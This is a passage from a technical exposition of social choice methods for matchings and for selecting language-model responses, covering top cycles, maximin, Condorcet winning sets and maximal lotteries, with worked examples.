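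Brandt and colleagues also determine the size of the top cycle, the smallest set of assignments in which each member beats every outsider. An ordinary election can have a top cycle of any size. With at least five people and as many items, only five sizes are possible:

- One assignment, if everyone has a different favourite.
- Two, if exactly two people share a favourite and also share a second choice that is nobody's favourite, while all the other favourites are different.
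- All but two of the n! assignments, if neither of these applies and the same pattern as in the second case occurs at the bottom of the rankings.
- All but one, if neither of the first two cases applies and everyone has a different last choice.
- All n! assignments in every other case.

For five people, the top cycle can contain 1, 2, 118, 119 or all 120 assignments. Smaller groups have some exceptions. With four people, for instance, the top cycle can also leave out three of the 24 assignments.

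The top cycle therefore rarely narrows the choice. Because of ties, it can contain every assignment even when some are popular. As with the majority votes in McKelvey's theorem, a series of proposals can usually lead from any assignment to any other, without a majority opposing any step. In one of the paper's examples, there is a path to every other assignment even from a poor assignment of seven items in which many people have their last choice.

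An assignment is Pareto-optimal if no change would benefit somebody without harming anyone else. The group can find one by letting people take turns picking their favourite remaining item. Brandt and colleagues prove that every Pareto-optimal assignment beats or ties with at least half of all assignments.

The proof pairs each rival with its reverse. If the rival gives person 1 the item that person 2 has, the reverse gives person 2 the item that person 1 has. If person 1 gains under the rival, person 2 must lose under the reverse, since otherwise the two could swap and both benefit. Every gain under a rival therefore matches a loss under its reverse. If the rival wins, its reverse must lose, so at most half of the rivals can win.

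### Beating every rival

A matching is strongly popular if it strictly beats every other matching, which makes it a Condorcet winner. When there are as many items as people and everybody ranks all the items, this happens only if each person can have their favourite. Otherwise, somebody without their favourite could swap with whoever has it. The first person votes for the swap and the other can at most cancel that vote, so the original matching doesn't strictly beat the new one. If ten people choose their favourites at random from ten items, all ten favourites are different only about 0.04% of the time.

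The question is much harder when people form groups of any size. Gilboa (2026), in *Complexity of Strong Popularity in Hedonic Games*, studies two models of how people might value the groups they could join. In both, each person assigns a positive or negative number to every other person. In the first model, a person's utility is the sum of these numbers over the other members of their group. In the second, it is the average over the whole group, counting themselves as zero.

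Gilboa proves that in both models, deciding whether a strongly popular division into groups exists is complete for the class PCW (Polynomial Condorcet Winner). In the problem that defines this class, the candidates are all strings of n zeros and ones, the voters are computer circuits that score every string, and the question is whether some string beats all the others. Any problem of this kind can be translated into one about dividing people into groups, so the grouping problem is at least as hard. PCW contains all of NP, so a fast method for either model would also solve every problem in NP quickly.

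Gilboa cites earlier work showing that even checking whether a given division is popular or strongly popular is coNP-complete in these models, so there is probably no efficient test like the one for roommates.

The first model is easy if nobody assigns anyone a negative number, because putting everybody in one group then gives each person the highest possible sum. This arrangement is always popular, so it is the only one that could be strongly popular. Whether it is depends on how people are linked, where two people are linked if at least one assigns the other a positive number. If the links connect everyone, any division separates somebody from a person they value, and nobody gains, so the single group wins the vote. If they don't, the group can split into parts with no links between them without affecting anyone, and the vote is a tie. In the second model, the problem remains PCW-complete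 even without negative numbers, because adding people to a group can lower the average and give members a reason to prefer a smaller group.

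## What to choose when nothing is undefeated

A company that must publish one answer, or a university that must fill its rooms, still has to choose when every option loses to another. A randomised policy would be undefeated in win rate, but people may not accept a random choice. Several methods pick a fixed option instead, and they can select different ones. Suppose 100 people rank four responses as follows.

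| People | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 18 | a, b, c, d |
| 14 | b, c, a, d |
| 3 | b, c, d, a |
| 17 | c, a, b, d |
| 16 | d, a, b, c |
| 16 | d, b, c, a |
| 16 | d, c, a, b |

Forty-eight people rank response d first, and forty-nine rank it last. The other three responses form a cycle like Condorcet's. Each entry below is the percentage of people who prefer the row response to the column response.

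| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 67 | 34 | 49 |
| b | 33 | – | 67 | 52 |
| c | 66 | 33 | – | 52 |
| d | 51 | 48 | 48 | – |

Every response loses at least one contest, so none is undefeated.

### The smallest worst defeat

The maximin rule picks the response whose worst defeat is the narrowest. In the example, a loses to c by 66 to 34, b loses to a by 67 to 33, and c loses to b by 67 to 33. Response d never loses by more than 52 to 48, so the rule picks d.

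A finite list always contains a response whose worst defeat is no larger than any other's, and you can find it in one pass through a complete table of pairwise votes. But that defeat can be large. If six people rank six responses in the same cyclic order, each starting from a different response, as in Condorcet's example, every response loses to another by five votes to one.

The main objection is that the rule ignores how many contests a response loses. If the three people who rank d third moved it to last place, d would lose to a, b and c, each by 52 to 48, and the rule would still pick it. One could defend the choice because no rival has much more support than d, which may matter if the aim is to avoid a strong campaign to replace it.

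For matchings, the worst defeat can be measured in two ways. The unpopularity margin is the largest number of votes by which any rival wins, and the unpopularity factor is the largest ratio of a rival's votes to the matching's own. Ruangwises and Itoh give an example in which the two measures disagree. Four people can form two pairs in three ways, and one of these matchings is popular. The second loses to it by one vote to none, while the third loses to each of the others by three votes to one. The second therefore has a smaller margin than the third (1 rather than 2) but a larger factor (infinite rather than 3).

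Both measures are practical to compute for a given matching. To test whether the factor exceeds a number k, Ruangwises and Itoh score every rival matching by adding 1 for each person who gains and subtracting k for each person who loses. The factor exceeds k exactly when some rival has a positive score, and finding the highest-scoring rival is a standard matching problem. Repeating the test with different values of k gives the factor.

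When people receive items, finding a matching with either the smallest margin or the smallest factor is NP-hard, a result Ruangwises and Itoh credit to McCutchen. In roommate problems with strict rankings, there is always a matching whose factor grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of people. But even finding a matching whose factor is less than 4/3 of the lowest possible is NP-hard.

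The measures may also fail to narrow the choice. In the earlier example of ten people with identical rankings of ten items, every complete assignment has a margin of 8 and a factor of 9.

### Losing at most half the contests

An option is semi-popular if it loses at most half of its contests. Some option always meets this condition, because every defeat for one option is a victory for another, so they can't all lose more often than they win. Copeland's rule, which counts victories, always finds one. In the example, b and c lose one contest out of three, while a and d lose two. This condition therefore rules out d, the maximin choice. (Brandt and colleagues count an assignment as tying with itself, which hardly matters among millions of assignments but would let a and d through here.)

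When items are being assigned, taking turns to pick always produces a semi-popular assignment. This follows from the earlier result about Pareto-optimal assignments. Roommate problems are harder. According to Brandt and colleagues, Kavitha and Vaish found a randomised approximation method for semi-popular matchings, but they also proved that finding a matching with the best overall record is NP-hard.

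Semi-popularity is a weak condition when there are many options. With ten people and ten items, a semi-popular assignment could lose to about 1.8 million others. Whether an option is semi-popular also depends on which others are on the list. If someone adds two paraphrases of a to the example, and people judge them as they judge a, then b loses three of its five contests and is no longer semi-popular, although nobody has changed their mind.

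### Any member of the top cycle

The top cycle is never empty and is easy to compute from a complete table of responses. In the example, a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, so the top cycle includes all four responses and rules nothing out. If the three people who rank d third moved it to last place, the top cycle would shrink to a, b and c, excluding d, which the maximin rule picks.

The top cycle can even contain a response that everybody ranks below another. Suppose three people rank four responses in the orders abcd, bcda and cdab. By two votes to one, a beats b, b beats c and d beats a. All three people prefer c to d, yet d belongs to the top cycle because it beats a. The problem is worse for assignments, because the top cycle usually contains almost all of them.

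Brandt and colleagues also study a narrower choice, the uncovered set. When there are no ties, one response covers another if it beats that response and everything that response beats. In the example, c covers d because c beats both d and a, the only response that d beats. Nothing covers a, b or c, so these three form the uncovered set. Brandt and colleagues checked every combination of rankings for five people and five items, and the uncovered set most often contained two of the 120 possible assignments. No one yet knows whether an efficient method can find an uncovered assignment in larger problems.

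### Counting abstentions against change

One can also make a matching harder to defeat by counting indifferent people as its supporters. A matching is then majority stable if no rival is preferred to it by more than half of all people.

Aziz, Csáji and Cseh (2023), in *Computational complexity of k-stable matchings*, replace one half with other thresholds and ask when a suitable matching must exist. The answer depends on the type of problem:

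- When two sides rank each other strictly, a majority-stable matching always exists, because every popular matching is majority stable.
- In roommate problems with strict rankings, there is always a matching that no rival improves on for more than five sixths of the people. A threshold of two thirds can be too low. If 30 students consist of ten trios like the earlier one, in which each student accepts only the other two, some rival always makes at least 20 of them better off.
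- When people receive items, there may be no guarantee short of unanimity. With ten identical rankings, some rival always makes at least nine people better off.

A given assignment is easy to check by linking each person to every item they prefer to their own, then finding the largest number of people who can each take a different linked item. This is the most people that any rival assignment could help. But Aziz and colleagues prove that, for any fixed share strictly between zero and one, it is NP-complete to decide whether some assignment prevents every rival from helping that share of people. For roommates, the problem is NP-complete for shares up to two thirds and solvable in polynomial time above five sixths, while the complexity in between is unknown.

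The main objection to majority stability is that it doesn't count the people a change would harm and can allow a bad matching to qualify as stable. A matching can be majority stable even if another would help 50 people out of 100 and harm nobody. Aziz and colleagues accept that the unpopularity margin better measures how hard a matching is to defeat. They defend majority stability because people who would all gain from a change might protest together, even if it would make others worse off.

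This approach adds little for responses when everyone ranks them strictly, because nobody abstains. Raising the threshold until some response is undefeated then gives the maximin choice again.

### Choosing a small set

A developer who can offer several responses could also show both a and d in the example and let each person use whichever they prefer. Only 17 people prefer b to both, and only 34 prefer c to both, so no other response has a majority against the pair.

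Elkind, Lang and Saffidine introduced the name "Condorcet winning set" for a set of options such that no outside option has a majority who prefer it to every member. (Liu and colleagues use the same name for the top cycle, a different concept.) A small set can qualify even when every option loses badly on its own. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) gives an example with six candidates in a cycle, where each loses to another by all votes but one, yet two candidates from opposite sides of the cycle form a Condorcet winning set.

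A simple method always finds such a set that is fairly small. Some option always beats or ties with at least half of the others. The method adds that option to the set, removes everything it beats or ties with, and repeats with the rest. *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* (2024) gives an upper bound of log₂ m, rounded up, on the size of a set found this way among m options. For a thousand options, the bound is ten.

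Song, Nguyen and Lin (2025) proved in *A Few Good Choices* that five options are always enough, however many there are to choose from. This is the best current bound, improving on an earlier bound of six. Some populations need three, and *Winning in the Limit* (2026) describes whether three are always enough as an open question. It also reports that two are almost always enough when a very large population ranks a fixed number of options at random.

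*An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. It uses a lottery D over the options and a threshold t between 0 and 1. An option is "high" for a person if the probability that they prefer it to a draw from D is greater than t. The first step is to find a D for which every option is high for at most a share 1 − t of people. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, with a technical adjustment for values exactly at the threshold, provides a lottery that draws only options that are high for the most people. A draw from D is high for any given person with probability at most 1 − t, so the drawn options are high for at most a share 1 − t of people on average. Since no option is high for more people than the drawn ones, this bound holds for every option.

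The second step is to draw k options from D. For each person, the probability is at least 1 − t that a single draw is good enough for them, meaning that anything they prefer to it is high. All k draws fail to be good enough with probability at most t^k. Some set of k options therefore fails at most a share t^k of people. Anyone who prefers an outside option to the whole set must either be among those people or consider the outside option high, so their share is at most

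1 − t + t^k.

With k = 5 and t ≈ 0.669, this is about 33.1% + 13.4% = 46.5%, less than a majority. The argument doesn't work for k = 4, where the lowest value is about 52.8%.

To find such a set, a developer needs to know how many people prefer each outside response to every member of the set. Pairwise margins can't determine this because they don't record which people hold each preference. With full rankings of a hundred responses, a computer could check all of the roughly 75 million sets of five. Without full rankings, the developer can propose a set and ask people directly whether they prefer an outside response to everything in it.

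Pairwise margins would be enough under a stronger requirement that every outside option lose to at least one individual member of the set. But then no fixed set size is always sufficient. According to Song and colleagues, a fixed size is enough if that member needs only 49% support against the outside option, but the best bound they cite is 3,927 options.

The main objection to a Condorcet winning set is that somebody must still choose from it. If the system draws one member at random, people who like only the other members lose the benefit of the set. Song and colleagues add that it makes little sense to judge a committee of 20 by each voter's favourite member alone. They propose comparing an outsider with each voter's t-th favourite member, where t is now a whole number. If t is large, a set of about 2t members can prevent a majority from preferring any outsider to their t-th favourite.

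For matchings, Connor and colleagues call the corresponding number the popular dimension. It is the number of matchings that always suffices if people judge a set by their best result in it and the indifferent abstain. The bound of five doesn't carry over, because it counts indifferent people as supporters of the set. But Connor and colleagues prove even lower bounds:

- Two assignments are always enough when people receive items, even with ties and unequal votes.
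- One matching is enough when two sides rank each other strictly and have equal votes. Two are enough for roommates under the same conditions.
- With ties or unequal votes, two-sided and roommate problems can need two matchings and never need more than three.

Two assignments help because each item can go to a different person in each. Suppose three people all rank the items A, B, C. Person 1 gets A in one assignment, person 2 gets A in the other, and person 3 gets B in one of them. Only person 3 could do better under a rival assignment, so the rival gets at most one vote. Persons 1 and 2 can't both keep A under the rival, so at least one of them votes against it, and it loses or ties. For items, the proof gives an efficient algorithm, but the group can't carry out both assignments at once. It would have to alternate between them or make a final choice.

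### The average value of a maximal lottery

If the policy can choose responses at random, a maximal lottery is another option. In the example, it gives a, b and c with probabilities of 34%, 32% and 34%. It ties with each of these and beats d about 51% of the time. It never gives d, the response a developer would choose to minimise the worst defeat.

An undefeated policy doesn't necessarily give people much value on average. Suppose each person assigns every response a value u between 0 and 1, and chooses y over z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))). A higher η means that people choose more decisively. Halpern and colleagues report results by Gölz and colleagues on how far a policy's average value can fall below the best possible average when each annotator makes only one comparison.

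For large η, the best possible average is at most about η/2 times the average under a maximal lottery, and no rule that uses the same data can guarantee a lower ratio. Choosing the response with the highest Borda score has a worst-case ratio of at least about η, twice the ratio for a maximal lottery. The known upper limit for that method grows with η².

When people choose decisively, the maximal lottery can pick an option with a much lower average value. Suppose 51% of people value y at 0.01 and z at 0, while 49% value y at 0 and z at 1. If η = 10, the first group chooses y only 52.5% of the time because they care little about the difference, and z wins about 73% of all comparisons. If η = 1,000, they almost always choose y, which then wins 51% of comparisons and gets all the probability in the maximal lottery. The average value of y is 0.0051, while that of z is 0.49, about 96 times as much.

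### Changes in the sample and the list

A small change in who takes part can greatly change a maximal lottery. Khalaf and colleagues describe two groups of users comparing three models. In the English-speaking group, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3. The Spanish-speaking group differs only in preferring model 3 to model 1, which creates a cycle. Every margin is 0.6.

If 51% of the votes come from the English-speaking group, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. If 49% do, the lottery gives models 1, 2 and 3 about 49.5%, 1% and 49.5%. A shift of two percentage points moves almost half the probability from model 1 to model 3. The effect on win rates is much smaller. If the developer used this second lottery when the English-speaking group had 51% of the votes, the strongest rival would win only 50.6% of comparisons against it.

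Khalaf and colleagues propose robust lotteries, which maximise the lowest win rate against any rival across a range of possible populations. In their LMArena data, the maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery also included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4, and its worst result across the four language groups was better than the maximal lottery's.

This protection can mean giving up an undefeated policy. Suppose the population has two groups: 60% of people prefer y to z, and the other 40% prefer z to y. The robust lottery gives each response half the time. It has a win rate of at least 25% within either group, whereas always giving y has a win rate of zero against z in the second group. But across the population, always giving y has a 55% win rate against the robust lottery.

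Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies of a response can also change a maximal lottery, however close they are to the original. Suppose a beats b with 50.1%, so the lottery always gives a. If someone adds a paraphrase of b that beats both a and b with 50.1%, the lottery always gives the paraphrase. An exact copy doesn't affect other responses, because it and the original share the original's probability. Khalaf and colleagues prove that other responses' probabilities also stay the same when the added variants do no better than the original against any rival.

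### What minorities get

A maximal lottery can exclude the first choice of a very large minority. In the example, 48% of people rank d first, but the lottery never selects d.

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose that each response's probability should be at least some positive fraction of the share of people who rank it first. They prove that neither maximal lotteries nor choosing the highest Borda score guarantees any such fraction. Maximal lotteries also violate monotonicity, the principle that a response shouldn't lose probability when people like it more. For instance, if a's margin over b in the example rose from 0.34 to 0.54 and nothing else changed, a's probability would fall from 34% to about 28%, because the lottery would choose c more often.

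The simplest proportional policy picks a person at random and gives their favourite response. In the example, it chooses a, b, c and d with probabilities of 18%, 17%, 17% and 48%. Its strongest rival, c, defeats it, but wins only 51% of comparisons.

The proportional policy can do much worse when there is a popular compromise. In the earlier example where Condorcet's three groups all rank the same compromise response second, the policy never gives that response and loses to it two thirds of the time.

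The proportional policy also needs information that pairwise comparisons don't provide. If half of a population ranks three responses abc and the other half cba, every contest is a tie. The same is true if half rank them bac and half cab. But a is the favourite of half the people in the first population and nobody in the second. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares of first choices are consistent with the pairwise data and construct a policy that gives each group at least a fraction of its share. They can also adjust the policy to favour a Condorcet winner more strongly, which makes it less proportional.

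A developer who can ask people for their favourites could also combine the two kinds of policy, using, say, a maximal lottery 90% of the time and a random person's favourite the other 10%. The probability of each response is then at least a tenth of the share of people who rank it first, and no rival can win more than 55% of comparisons against the combined policy. In the example, d would appear 4.8% of the time, and the strongest rival would win about 50.1% of comparisons.
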